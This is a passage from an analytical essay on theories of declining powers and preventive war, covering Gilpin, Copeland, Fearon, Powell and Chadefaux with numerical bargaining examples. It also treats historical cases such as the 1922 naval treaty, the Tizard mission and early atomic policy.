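This last finding is weaker than it sounds, because on the 2011 figures only three to seven declining powers did not retrench. If every declining power had a one-in-three chance of recovering whatever it did, the chance of seeing no recoveries would be 30 per cent in a group of three and about 6 per cent in a group of seven. States in mild decline may also find it easier both to retrench and to recover. The finding doesn't mean that most states that retrenched recovered.

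The cases also overlap. A review in Defense One (2018) noted that Britain is the declining power in six of the 16 cases and Germany the rising power in eight, so they cover fewer than 16 separate histories. The review also objected that losing first place in the world is different from losing a lower rank. This difference matters here because Gilpin's warnings about prestige and control of the system apply mainly to the leading state.

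Retrenchment is also a broad category. Gilpin treats concessions to the challenger as one form of it, but MacDonald and Parent (2021), in *Grand Strategies of Declining Powers*, list appeasement as a separate strategy. A high rate of retrenchment therefore doesn't show that leaders often gave ground to their main rival. They may have been saving money elsewhere to confront that rival, as Britain did before 1914.

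MacDonald and Parent (2024), in *The Dynamics of US Retrenchment in the Middle East*, argue that retrenchment is safer when capable local states can take over the burden, when defence is easier than conquest, and when a retreat in one place doesn't undermine commitments elsewhere. They disagree with Gilpin about the last condition. If commitments are separate, A can leave the second strait without inviting an attack on the first.

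The most serious objections concern the use of GDP. Thompson, Haynes and colleagues (2012) had already debated the 2011 article in an exchange of letters, *Decline and Retrenchment*. In *Decline or Renewal?*, a review of the book, Zelikow (2019) complains that GDP shows no American decline, even in the 1970s, and misses the disasters of Mao's China. He would have preferred to look for periods when governments themselves debated their decline. MacDonald and Parent reply that GDP is objective and that other measures don't work across different countries and periods.

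Zelikow agrees with their main argument and expects that a larger set of cases would support it, but his own Chinese examples are mixed. During the famine of 1958 to 1962, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. After the upheaval of the Cultural Revolution, it retrenched and sought better relations with the United States. Research that doesn't rely on GDP offers some support. Walker's (2008) doctoral dissertation, *Strategies of Prevention*, used a composite index of national capabilities to study Britain, Russia and the United States over long periods, and found that they tended to prefer non-military responses to rising challengers.

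But the data count only states that have already slipped in the GDP ranking, which is a more important gap for a theory of war, because a government may launch a preventive war before that happens. Germany does not appear as a declining power in 1914, although Zelikow describes its chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, worrying in July of that year about the rapid growth of Russia's military power. The data therefore leave out some of the states with the strongest motive to strike first.

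Russia's growth was partly the result of retrenchment. After its defeat by Japan in 1905, Russia gave up some of its ambitions in East Asia, settled its rivalry with Britain and rebuilt its economy and army. By 1912 the speed of its recovery was astonishing the rest of Europe. Zelikow thinks this success made Russian ministers more assertive and German leaders more afraid.

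## When does Copeland expect the declining state itself to strike?

A state's leaders can conclude that it will fall from the top of the GDP ranking years before it does. Copeland thinks great wars begin in those years. In *The Origins of Major War*, he explains when a dominant military power that expects to fall behind will attack and when it will respond less drastically.

Copeland assumes that states act rationally, want security, and cannot be sure what other states will want later. A declining leader therefore worries even about a challenger that is satisfied in Organski's sense.

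Copeland's theory covers only major wars. According to 韦 (2002), *对大战起源的另一种现实主义解读*, Wei Zongyou's review of Copeland's book, he defines these as wars of the highest intensity that involve all the great powers and could eliminate some of them. By that standard there have been ten since ancient Greece, counting the Cold War but not the Russo-Japanese War or the Vietnam War.

### An army that the economy can't sustain

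Copeland divides power into three kinds. Military power is the force a state has now, and economic power is its total output. Potential power is everything that could later become output, such as population, raw materials, technology, education and undeveloped land.

Suppose A's military strength is 100 and B's is 60, but A's economy is 80 and B's is 100. B also has three times as many people and a great deal of undeveloped land. If A spends 5 per cent of its output on arms, B can match it by spending 4 per cent. If B's economy then doubles, B needs only 2 per cent. A's generals can see that they would probably win a war this year and that no arms programme will preserve their advantage for long. If A had the larger economy and population, it could answer B's build-up with a bigger one and would have little reason to fight.

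Copeland thinks a state that leads in military power but trails in economic and potential power is very dangerous because its decline is both deep and inevitable. Deep means that it will end up far behind, and inevitable means that it will almost certainly fall unless it does something drastic. According to Wei, Copeland puts long-term stagnation in the economy, technology and society in the same category. He separates both from what he calls power oscillations, when a rival gains a temporary military advantage by doing well in an arms race or winning an ally. A state can usually correct an oscillation, so he expects it to respond with tough policies or a crisis, but rarely with war.

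### Why the number of great powers matters

A declining state also has to consider who else might join the war. Suppose a state's chance of winning equals its share of the power on the battlefield. If A has 100, B has 90, and there are no other great powers, A has a 53 per cent chance of winning. If a third power, C, also has 90 and joins B, A's chance drops to 36 per cent. To get back to 53 per cent, A would need a power of 200, more than twice that of either opponent. C can hurt A even by staying neutral, because C grows stronger relative to A and B while they exhaust each other.

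Copeland expects a declining state in a multipolar system, one with several great powers, to start a major war only if it has marked military superiority over each of the others. In a bipolar system, with two great powers, it may attack when the two are roughly equal, or even when it is weaker. He points out that Sparta and Athens, Carthage and Rome, and France and the Habsburgs were about equal when they went to war. Copeland thinks major war is much less likely in multipolar systems, whereas many neorealists, who explain war by the structure of the international system, think bipolar systems are safer.

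### Why decline often leads to a crisis

Wikisum's *Copeland*, a set of graduate students' notes on the book, lists five responses to decline, from soft-line to hard-line: accommodation, doing nothing, containment, starting a crisis and starting a war. A state picks the one that gives it the best chance of surviving. Soft-line policies let the decline continue, so the state may face an attack later, when it is weak. Hard-line policies may stop the decline, but they may also lead to a war that nobody wants, as each side arms, mobilises and stakes its reputation on not backing down.

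In this example, A has a 70 per cent chance of surviving a war fought now. If A declines deeply, there is a 50 per cent chance that B attacks later, and A has a 20 per cent chance of surviving such an attack. If the decline is shallow, the chance of attack is 5 per cent and A's chance of surviving it is 50 per cent. Containment has a 20 per cent chance of halting the decline and a 3 per cent chance of causing an immediate war, while for a crisis the chances are 50 and 10 per cent. Neither policy can halt an inevitable decline.

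| A's policy | Chance of survival: shallow decline | Deep decline that A can still halt | Deep and inevitable decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodation | 98% | 60% | 60% |
| Containment | 97% | 68% | 60% |
| Crisis | 96% | 79% | 61% |
| War | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Copeland expects the declining state to strike only when its decline is both deep and inevitable, because a crisis would then carry risks without stopping the decline. If the decline is deep but the state can still stop it, a crisis is the best choice. If the decline is shallow, accommodation is best. Most declines probably don't meet both conditions for war, which would explain why they produce more confrontations than attacks.

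The example ignores the possibility that accommodation makes B less likely to attack. If it cut the probability of a later attack from 50 to 10 per cent, A's chance of survival would be 92 per cent and accommodation would be by far the best policy, even in a deep and inevitable decline. Organski's followers would rely on accommodation having this effect. In Copeland's theory, A can't, because it can never be sure of B's future intentions, though a 10 per cent estimate already allows for considerable doubt.

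A crisis can turn into war in several ways. A government that has already chosen war may use the crisis as a pretext. Another may want concessions but prefer war to the status quo if it doesn't get them. A third may prefer the status quo to war until it has made threats, and then fight to avoid looking weak. Either side may also attack preemptively.

### Germany in 1914

Organski's school treats Germany as the challenger before the First World War, because it was catching up with Britain. Copeland treats Germany as the dominant military power and Russia as the rising state. Some of his evidence comes from Organski's own school. Jacek Kugler and William Domke estimated that in 1914 Germany was almost as powerful militarily as Britain, Russia and France combined. On that estimate, Germany would have had the marked superiority that Copeland thinks an attacker needs in a multipolar system.

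Copeland relies heavily on German documents. As Wei describes the argument, German leaders increasingly believed after 1900 that they would need a preventive war, and after 1904 they thought their forces were superior. But Russia was industrialising quickly and had far greater potential power, so waiting favoured Russia. Germany expanded its armed forces, planned for a war on two fronts and used the press to prepare the public. When a Bosnian Serb assassinated the heir to the Austrian throne at Sarajevo in June 1914, German leaders used the crisis to start the war they had prepared for and blame Russia and France.

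The historian Fritz Fischer also held Germany responsible, but he thought its leaders wanted war to escape a domestic crisis. Copeland argues instead that they went to war despite domestic pressure to avoid it. An essay in The American Interest combines the two explanations. It agrees that German leaders feared decline, because Russia was about to complete railways that would speed up its mobilisation and France was extending conscription. But it also says that Germany was an ambitious power that wanted to dominate Europe before its opportunity disappeared, and that failure abroad might have made conflicts at home unmanageable.

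This disagreement about motives matters for policy. An agreement limiting Russian railways and troops might in principle have satisfied Germany if it wanted only security, but it would not have been enough if Germany wanted to dominate Europe.

Other scholars see the war as a miscalculation. They can point out that the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, urged Austria to accept mediation on the night of 29 July. Copeland's argument can explain this as part of the effort to make Russia look like the aggressor, which is plausible because German leaders cared a great deal about who would get the blame. But if a telegram urging restraint fits the theory as well as a belligerent one, the diplomatic record of those last days can do little to test it.

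### Cuba in 1962

In October 1962, American aircraft photographed nuclear missile sites that Soviet troops were building in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Six days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed. In return, Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

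Copeland argues that in each of the key crises of the early Cold War, the state that foresaw decline began the dangerous phase. In Cuba, the United States fits this description. It had a large lead in long-range nuclear weapons, which the Soviet missiles in Cuba would have quickly narrowed. The United States could reverse this power oscillation if it acted before the missiles were ready. Kennedy's advisers also considered air strikes and an invasion, but a blockade offered a good chance of removing the missiles at a lower risk of war.

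Even Kennedy's own government disagreed about the military importance of the missiles. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told colleagues on the first day that the missiles hardly changed the strategic balance and were mainly a domestic political problem. The Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. If McNamara was right, Kennedy was protecting his credibility after publicly warning the Soviet Union in September not to put such missiles in Cuba, and a theory about shifts in power explains little about his response.

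It is also unclear who started the crisis. The American Interest describes the deployment as a gamble by a Soviet leader whose growing missile force had made him bolder, which would make it a case of a rising state taking risks. But Khrushchev was still far behind, and he may have gambled because he feared that the American lead was becoming permanent. Copeland's rule holds if Kennedy began the crisis or if Khrushchev began it out of fear of falling further behind, and fails only if Khrushchev acted from confidence.

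### When a state expects to lose its trade

In the 2000 book, a state declines because its economy stagnates, its rival has more potential, or the military balance shifts against it. Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2014) adds that a state can also decline because a foreign supplier or customer stops trading with it.

Copeland explains the idea with a numerical example in McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, an exchange between him and three reviewers of the book. A and B each begin with an economy of 100. Trade raises A's to 107 and B's to 110, and both reorganise their industries around it. If the trade then stops, A's economy falls to 95 and B's to 85. Liberal theorists, who think trade promotes peace, count only the 10 units that B would no longer gain. Realists, who worry about vulnerability, count the 15 units by which B would fall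 below its starting point. Copeland adds the two together, so B depends on the trade for 25 units and A for only 12.

If B's leaders expect the trade to continue, their dependence on it gives them a strong reason to behave moderately. If they expect A to cut them off, they foresee a fall from 110 to 85 and may consider using force to secure what they need. A can therefore turn a rising state that would otherwise be content to wait into a declining one. Current trade is a poor guide to this danger, because trade can be high while leaders already expect to lose it. Copeland thinks this was Germany's position between 1900 and 1914.

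One reviewer, Patrick Shea, objected that B could reorganise its industries again and return to 100. Copeland replied that if this took five years, A and two neighbouring states might by then have reached 120, 130 and 115. B would have recovered in absolute terms but would still be weaker than all three.

### Japan in 1941

Japan depended on the United States for most of its oil. The American government required licences for exports of key materials from 1940 and froze Japanese assets in July 1941, after Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina. Oil shipments then stopped. Copeland writes that Japan's government made three diplomatic attempts that year to get the sanctions eased, and moved decisively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not give way. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

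Japan's military prospects were getting worse too. The US Congress had voted for a huge naval expansion in 1940. The American Interest quotes Admiral Yamamoto as warning that anyone who had seen Detroit's car factories and the Texas oil fields knew that Japan could not win a naval race.

In Copeland's unusual account, Roosevelt kept the sanctions to prevent a Japanese attack on the Soviet Union. Copeland argues that Japan would have attacked if it had got its oil back, forcing the Soviets to divide their forces just when they were needed to stop Hitler. Roosevelt therefore accepted that the sanctions would push Japan south, towards a war with the United States. Lehmann (2009) also concludes that the embargo was deliberate and traces the policy behind it to the years after the First World War.

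Shea asks why Japan did not attack before it lost its oil if expectations matter so much. Copeland answers that great powers usually try diplomacy first because they know that hostile moves provoke further restrictions. Shea also points out that, on Copeland's account, Japan would have gone to war with somebody whatever Roosevelt did. Copeland accepts this and says he is explaining why Japan fought the United States in particular.

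The reviewers also disputed Japan's motives. Benjamin Fordham noted that Japanese leaders went to war though many of them thought they would probably lose, and that assassinations had helped to produce this uncompromising group. A different government might have given up its ambitions in China. Richard Maass doubted that anyone could separate Japan's fear of decline from its wish to dominate the region. Their objections are strong because the oil embargo threatened Japan's survival as a great power only if its leaders refused to abandon the conquests that had provoked it.

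Japan also fits the 2000 theory poorly, because it was far weaker than the United States and so lacked the superiority that Copeland expects of an attacker in a multipolar system. Desperation over trade seems able to cause attacks that the theory would rule out.

### How strong is the evidence, and why trade with a rival at all?

Copeland studied 40 periods between 1790 and 1991 and found that economic interdependence mattered in 30 of them. He says his theory explains at least part of what happened in 87 per cent of those 30, or 65 per cent of all 40, while the liberal argument does so in 7 per cent of the 40. In McAllister and colleagues, Fordham objects that Copeland chose periods that ended in crises or wars and left out peaceful relationships, such as that between Britain and the United States after 1896, which would make trade look less useful for keeping the peace than it is. He also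 objects that the book covers some cases in a few sentences.

It is also hard to know what leaders expected. Nobody surveyed them at the time, so Copeland relies on their documents. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that he does not trace these expectations to objective features of the international system. Without such a link, a government can use his theory to understand a rival's fears but will struggle to predict them.

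In the example, B gains more from trade than A does, so A is helping its rival catch up. Maass asked the more basic question of why a leading state that cares about its security would do that. Copeland says the trade gives A leverage, because B has a reason to behave well as long as it wants the trade to continue. He adds that A knows B's growth doesn't come only from trade and may slow for other reasons. Copeland's example is American trade with China between 1985 and 2010.

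Copeland's theory comes closer to a case for sharing than any other major theory of decline. The declining state gives its rival something that makes the rival stronger and receives good behaviour in exchange. This works only while the rival believes the supply will continue, so using the supply as leverage can destroy that leverage. The United States has run this risk by restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, a review of Copeland's work, describes his recommended policy as military deterrence combined with a promise that trade will continue if the rival avoids aggression.

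Copeland, in *A World Safe for Commerce* (2024), extends the theory to American foreign policy since the Revolution. According to the Independent Institute's review, he attributes the Revolution to colonial merchants' worsening trade prospects, while other historians stress ideology or domestic politics. If he is right, Britain, then the leading commercial power, created its own challenger by restricting trade.

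Copeland regards the two states' inability to commit to good behaviour in the future as the main obstacle to peace. B's leaders must guess whether A will cut them off once they depend on A, and A's leaders must guess whether B will turn on them once trade has made B strong.

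## When is no peaceful bargain good enough for a declining state?

The leaders in Copeland's theory have to guess what a rival will want in ten years. The political scientist James Fearon showed that a declining state can have reason to attack even if it knows exactly what its rival wants. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that wars are costly. Suppose A and B dispute the tolls from the strait, which are worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.8, and fighting would cost each side 0.05. A can then expect 0.75 from a war and B 0.15, so both do better under any settlement that gives A between 0.75 and 0.85. This range is as wide as the combined costs of the war, so it always exists. Fearon asks why two governments would fail to settle within it.

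Fearon gives two main reasons why states may fail to reach a peaceful bargain. Each government may know things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and have reason to bluff about them. Or the two may face a commitment problem, in which one side will later have both the power and the incentive to break the deal. He gives less weight to a third explanation, that some prizes can't be divided, and Powell (2006) rejects it altogether in *War as a Commitment Problem*. A and B could draw lots for an indivisible strait, with A holding 80 of the 100 tickets, and avoid the losses of war. If they don't, it is because neither trusts the other to accept the result.

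### A model with two periods

A declining leader faces the commitment problem. Suppose the tolls are worth 1 now and 1 later. A would win a war now with probability pH and a war later with a lower probability, pL. The winner keeps the strait for good, so a war now decides who gets the tolls in both periods. War costs A cA and B cB, and each side pays only once.

In the later period, B can expect 1 − pL − cB from fighting. It won't settle for less, so A can get at most pL + cB. In the present period, B can offer A no more than all the tolls, which are worth 1. The best peaceful outcome A can hope for is therefore 1 + pL + cB, while fighting now is worth 2pH − cA. A prefers war to anything B can credibly offer if

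2pH − pL − (cA + cB) > 1.

| | A's chance of winning, now and later | Cost of war to each side | Left side of the condition | A's value of fighting now | A's best possible peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, cheap war | 0.8, then 0.4 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.55 | 1.45 |
| Smaller shift | 0.8, then 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.55 | 1.65 |
| Costlier war | 0.8, then 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.55 |

In the first case, A fights even if B hands over all of the present tolls. Both would do better under a binding treaty that gave A 80 per cent of the tolls in each period. A would get 1.6 instead of 1.55, and B would get 0.4 instead of 0.35. But B's share in the later period would be only 0.2, and it could get 0.55 by fighting then. A knows that B would break the treaty if nothing enforced it, so A fights now.

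A deal is possible in the other two cases, but only if the rising state makes concessions. With the smaller shift, A can expect at most 0.65 later, so it needs at least 0.9 of the tolls now, well above the 0.75 it could expect from a war over this period's tolls alone. Organski's followers would have the leader make concessions to the challenger before parity, but in this model the challenger makes them because its main problem in the early period is to survive until it is strong.

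The result also depends on who has more bargaining power in later negotiations. The condition above assumes that A gets the whole benefit of avoiding a later war, which favors A. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) presents a two-period version in which the rising state makes all the offers and gives the leader only what it could get by fighting. If both sides value the later period as much as the present one, the costs of war then have no effect on A's choice, because A in effect bears its own costs whether war comes now or later. A fights whenever 2pH − pL > 1, that is, whenever B's chance of winning more than doubles. Under that rule, higher war costs no longer prevent war in the third case.

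### Afraid of the peace

The declining state in this model fears a poor settlement later rather than a later attack. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it still would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain very hard over the price.

The same fear played a part in 1914. Russia might have liked to promise never to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making, because as Russia grew stronger, Austria would have given way and Russia would have pressed harder, whatever it had originally intended. This logic made Berlin more willing to risk war, though Fearon doesn't claim that it produced the war by itself.

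A also has a credibility problem. If it could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms, B's new strength would not improve B's bargaining position, and A would have no need to fight now. But once B is stronger, A will prefer a poor settlement to a war it would probably lose.

Better information can make war more likely. Powell argues that the 1930s don't fit well with models in which fully informed states always settle. British leaders were unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made concessions partly to find out. As they learned more, they became more willing to fight. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the east that "I don't see any way of accommodating him".

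The model's weakest assumption is that a victory now also settles the later period. Organski and Kugler's phoenix factor suggests that a defeated B may recover. If B were back on its old growth path by the later period, A would win only the present tolls by fighting. It could have got at least as much from them by negotiating, without the cost of war.

### Fast and slow decline

Powell found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war. Peace creates a surplus by saving what fighting would destroy, and bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than that surplus from one period to the next. In one version, war permanently destroys a fraction d of the prize. If the two states care a great deal about the future, the declining one fights when its chance of victory is about to drop by more than d/(1 − d). That threshold is about 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth of the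 prize, and about 43 points if it would destroy 30 per cent.

Fearon includes preemptive war in this account. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that negotiates for another day gives the enemy the chance to strike first, which is itself a sudden shift in power. Fearon doubts that such advantages are often big enough to rule out every deal. He thinks they usually narrow the range of possible settlements, which makes other problems more likely to end in war.

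Powell's condition concerns the change from one period to the next, so a slow decline may never meet it. Colin Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, showed that a slow decline can still lead to war if it goes on long enough. Suppose B's chance of winning rises from 0.2 to 0.6 over ten years, by 4 points a year, and war would permanently destroy a tenth of the value of the strait. Each year's change is well below the 11 points that Powell's condition requires. But B can always wait ten years and then fight, so it won't agree to a long-term settlement worth less to it than doing so. If both states value each year 5 per cent less than the one before, waiting and fighting is worth 32 per cent of the strait's total value to B. A can therefore get at most 68 per cent from a settlement, but can expect 72 per cent by fighting today.

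If they discount the future by 10 per cent a year instead, the most B can get by waiting falls to 21 per cent, which leaves up to 79 per cent for A and makes a deal possible. A slow decline makes a deal easier because distant losses count for less, so it does little to restrain a patient government. Patience makes a declining state more willing to fight, even though it encourages cooperation in many other settings.

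How a model treats the costs of war matters as much as how fast power shifts. In Fearon's version, the two states bargain for ever but bear the costs of a war only once. If they discount by 10 per cent a period and A's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.8 to 0.75, A still fights unless the war would cost it more than two and a half periods' worth of all the tolls. This makes preventive war look worthwhile far too often. Powell's assumption that war does permanent damage gives a more believable answer for modern great-power wars, and nuclear weapons make d very large.

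A leader could have a reason to fight even if power weren't shifting, because keeping a lead costs money. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would "drive us to war" or into dictatorship, though Eisenhower never acted on the thought. In Powell's model, at least one of two patient states prefers to fight if war would permanently destroy a smaller fraction of their combined resources than they spend each year on deterring one another. For example, if they spend 12 per cent a year and a war would destroy 8 per cent, at least one of them prefers war.

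### Bargaining over power itself

So far, A and B have bargained only over tolls, but B, the rising state, could also offer to limit the shift in power. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to give away some of its new strength, because that may save it from attack. He sees an example in the old European practice of compensation, in which a power that gained territory was expected to let the others make gains too.

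In the first case in the table, war is worth 0.35 to B. Suppose B agrees to keep its navy small enough that A's later chance of winning is 0.6 instead of 0.4. B can then keep 0.1 of the tolls now and 0.35 later. This total of 0.45 is more than war is worth to B, and A gets the 1.55 it could have expected from fighting.

Chadefaux proved a general version of this. If two states can bargain over capabilities as well as over the prize, every equilibrium of his two-period model is peaceful, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. On this view, a shift in power can't explain a war by itself. Something must also have stopped the two sides from negotiating over the shift. His examples of such negotiations include the demilitarisation of the Rhineland after 1919, the removal of Soviet missiles from Cuba, and the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union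 gave up their intermediate-range missiles. He also cites France's decision on 30 July 1914 to pull its troops ten kilometres back from the German border. Germany declared war on France four days later, so an offer of restraint can come too late or be too small.

Chadefaux gives several reasons why states may fail to limit a shift by agreement:

- Other countries are involved. B may need its navy against C and be unable to give it up for A's sake.
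- Domestic politics may make the concession too costly for the government that has to offer it.
- Capabilities may not be easy to separate from other benefits. B could scrap warships, but not the steel industry that makes them and also employs its people.
- One state may care more about the future than the other.

The third problem is hardest to solve for the kind of power Organski and Copeland worry about, because no government will agree to educate fewer children to reassure a neighbour.

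Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that the standard commitment argument overstates the danger of an attack because it treats the rising state as passive. In his models, rising states can often avert an attack by reassuring the declining state, mainly by limiting their own gains. Between 1949 and 1955, for example, West Germany joined the European Coal and Steel Community and accepted limits on its rearmament to calm French fears. Rising states do this only if they fear an attack. In the 1930s, Germany could see that France was unwilling to act, so it took the Rhineland and the Sudetenland instead. Egypt did nothing to reassure Israel between 1952 and 1956, largely for domestic reasons, and Israel invaded Sinai. Three cases can't establish how often reassurance works, but they suggest that a declining state's leader will get fewer concessions if visibly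 unwilling to fight.

### When a concession feeds the next demand

Some concessions change the balance of power themselves. Land is the classic case, since it brings in revenue and may be easier to defend. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) found that if the odds of victory change smoothly with the amount of land a state holds, the two states never fight, even though each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. The state making the demands takes a slice each time that is just small enough for the other to prefer losing it to going to war.

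In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. If a war would cost the victim twice the yearly value of all the land, and both states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the rival can take 2 per cent of the land each year without provoking a war. A country that starts with half of the land would lose all of it in 25 years, accepting each loss because fighting would be worse.

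Whether the smaller state's losses stop depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of victory. If a small gain in territory makes victory much more likely, which Fearon calls offence dominance, the smaller state ends up with little or nothing. If small gains matter less, the two states settle into a rough balance almost regardless of how much territory each began with.

War becomes possible when ceding a small piece of territory would sharply raise the other state's odds of winning a war, for example because the piece contains a mountain pass. There may then be no piece small enough to be worth conceding. In 1939, Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to press for more. Powell has since qualified this result, finding that even a small jump in the odds can lead to war if the state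 demanding more also makes all the offers. If the other state makes the offers, and war permanently destroys a tenth of the prize, the jump has to be at least 11 percentage points for war to occur.

A leader can share capabilities gradually, handing over older engines before newer ones and pausing after each to see what B does. This resembles ceding ordinary farmland. Handing over a complete set of warship designs is more like ceding the pass, because A can't take the knowledge back.

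### What sharing could add

All these bargains divide a prize of fixed size. Sharing might be worthwhile for a declining leader if it made the prize bigger. The numbers that follow are hypothetical.

Suppose the tolls from a strait are worth 1, and A will later hold 0.6 of them if it doesn't share its ships and charts with B. If A shares now, B will catch up faster and A will later hold only 0.5 of the tolls. But joint patrols will clear the strait of pirates, more merchants will use it, and the tolls will be worth 1.4. A will then get 0.7 instead of 0.6, so it should share. A breaks even if the tolls are worth 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, so it loses by sharing if their value rises by less than a fifth.

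Sharing could also make a bargain possible where A would otherwise fight. In the first case in the table, A fights because the best possible peace is worth 1.45 to it and war is worth 1.55. Suppose sharing raises the later prize to 1.4 but cuts A's later chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.3. If the extra 0.4 would vanish in a war, B can expect 0.65 from fighting later. A could then get as much as 0.75 in the later period, which would raise the total value of peace to 1.75. If the extra 0.4 would instead go to the winner of a war, B can expect 0.93 from fighting later. A could then get no more than 0.47 in the later period, and because peace would be worth at most 1.47 in total, A would still prefer to fight now. A leader should therefore be more willing to share something that works only while both sides take part, such as a joint patrol, than something that B could keep and use alone.

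The example leaves out A's concern for its position relative to B. Sharing turns A's lead of 0.6 to 0.4 into a tie at 0.7 each, so B gains three times as much as A. A should refuse to share if it minds a gain for B more than a third as much as it values an equal gain for itself. Concern about relative position is reasonable if B might later spend the tolls on warships, which is Copeland's worry about trade. It makes less sense if war is out of the question and B will spend the tolls on roads.

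The example also covers only one period. Suppose that in the next period A would have held 0.5 of a prize worth 1 without sharing, but with sharing it holds only 0.25 of a prize worth 1.4, because B learned so much from A's ships. Over the two periods, A gets 1.05 with sharing and 1.1 without it, so sharing leaves A better off in the first period but worse off overall. A would need to know how much of B's later growth came from what A had shared, and B has reason to claim that it would have grown as much anyway.

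## What have leading states done when a technological lead was about to end?

British and American governments faced a real version of A's problem four times between 1921 and 1964. Each time, officials had a lead in an important military technology, doubted it would last, and argued about what to do with it.

### Britain accepts battleship parity, 1921–22

Britain came out of the First World War with the largest navy in the world. Its main strength was its capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that most admirals expected to decide a war at sea. But Britain had completed only one since the war, and its best ships carried 15-inch guns. In 1916 the US Congress had voted for 16 new capital ships with 16-inch guns. If American yards finished them, the United States would have the stronger modern fleet by about the mid-1920s.

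Britain could try to outbuild the Americans, and in October 1921 it ordered four very large battlecruisers. But the economy was in a slump, and Britain owed the United States more than $4 billion in war debts. It could also renew its alliance with Japan, the third naval power. That would have helped offset the American fleet but angered the United States, and Canada opposed it. Or it could accept naval equality with the United States. The government had moved towards this in 1920, when it asked only that the navy be no weaker than any other.

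Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington Conference in November 1921 with a surprising offer. The United States would scrap 15 older capital ships and the 15 it was building, about 846,000 tons, if Britain scrapped about 583,000 tons and Japan about 449,000. Britain accepted the principle within days. Under the Five-Power Treaty of February 1922, Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships once they had replaced their existing fleets. Japan could have 315,000 tons, making the ratio 5:5:3, and France and Italy could have 175,000 each. The five governments also agreed to build almost no new capital ships for ten years, and Britain let its alliance with Japan lapse.

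Britain gave up its claim to the strongest fleet in return for the United States giving up most of the ships that would have overtaken it. This is the kind of deal Chadefaux describes, in which the rising state limits its own rise, except that the United States had little to fear from a British attack. The United States offered restraint largely because Congress and the voters didn't want to pay for the ships. Britain did better than it could have expected from a race, in which it would probably have come second at great expense. The deal was a bargain rather than sharing, because Britain handed over no designs or ships.

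The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the smaller warships that protect trade, and Britain and the United States quarrelled about them for years. Talks at Geneva collapsed in 1927, and the two countries did not settle the matter until 1930. Their parity in battleships lasted, partly because the United States was slow to build up to its limits. Japan, limited to three-fifths of the British and American battleship tonnage, was less content and renounced the treaty at the end of 1934. To secure good relations with the United States, Britain had given up its alliance with Japan, which later became an enemy, though nobody can know whether the alliance would have restrained Japan.

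### Britain gives away its radar, 1940

In 1940 Britain's most valuable secret was the cavity magnetron, which the physicists Henry Boot and John Randall had developed (Brittain, 1985, *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*). It generates very short radio waves at high power, which made accurate radar possible in sets small enough for an aircraft. Westholme Publishing, describing a book on the subject, calls it hundreds of times more powerful than any other generator in use.

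Britain's main worry was that it might lose the war before the magnetron had done much good. Its factories couldn't produce enough radar sets, and France had fallen in June 1940. Britain was less worried that the Americans would soon invent a magnetron of their own, because a lead of this kind can become worthless even if no rival catches up.

Bournemouth University's *The Tizzard Mission* describes how the British government changed its mind about sharing radar with the United States. Early in 1940 the scientist Sir Henry Tizard proposed sharing it so that Britain could use American production facilities. Winston Churchill and the radar pioneer Robert Watson-Watt disagreed. Tizard nevertheless arranged for a colleague, A. V. Hill, to explore the idea in Washington, and Hill's report was optimistic. By July, with France defeated and the Battle of Britain under way, the idea had become much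 more acceptable. Tizard's team of seven was in Washington by 12 September.

The British team took blueprints and prototypes to the United States while it was still neutral. Pearl Harbor was more than a year away, and Evanson points out in *The Tizard Mission* that nobody knew whether the United States would enter the war. Britain hoped for money, factories and perhaps eventually an ally, but it handed over the magnetron without any guarantee of getting them.

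Britain did gain the use of American factories. Griffiths writes that the Americans immediately saw the importance of the magnetron and put it into production, and that their version of a British magnetron radar entered service in October 1943. MIT News credits the Tizard mission with helping to make the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a major federally funded research university, so some of the long-term benefit of a British invention went to American science. But secrecy would not have kept the magnetron exclusively British for long, because German troops recovered one from a bomber that came down near Rotterdam in February 1943.

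British scientists also shared their early research on an atomic bomb with the United States, but this did not oblige a later Congress to share in return. In 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which cut off the flow of American nuclear information to other countries, including Britain, so Britain had to build its own bomb.

### The United States considers sharing control of the bomb, 1945–46

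The United States had atomic bombs and the plants and experts to make them. It shared part of the theoretical knowledge and the raw materials with Britain and Canada, but no other country was close to matching it.

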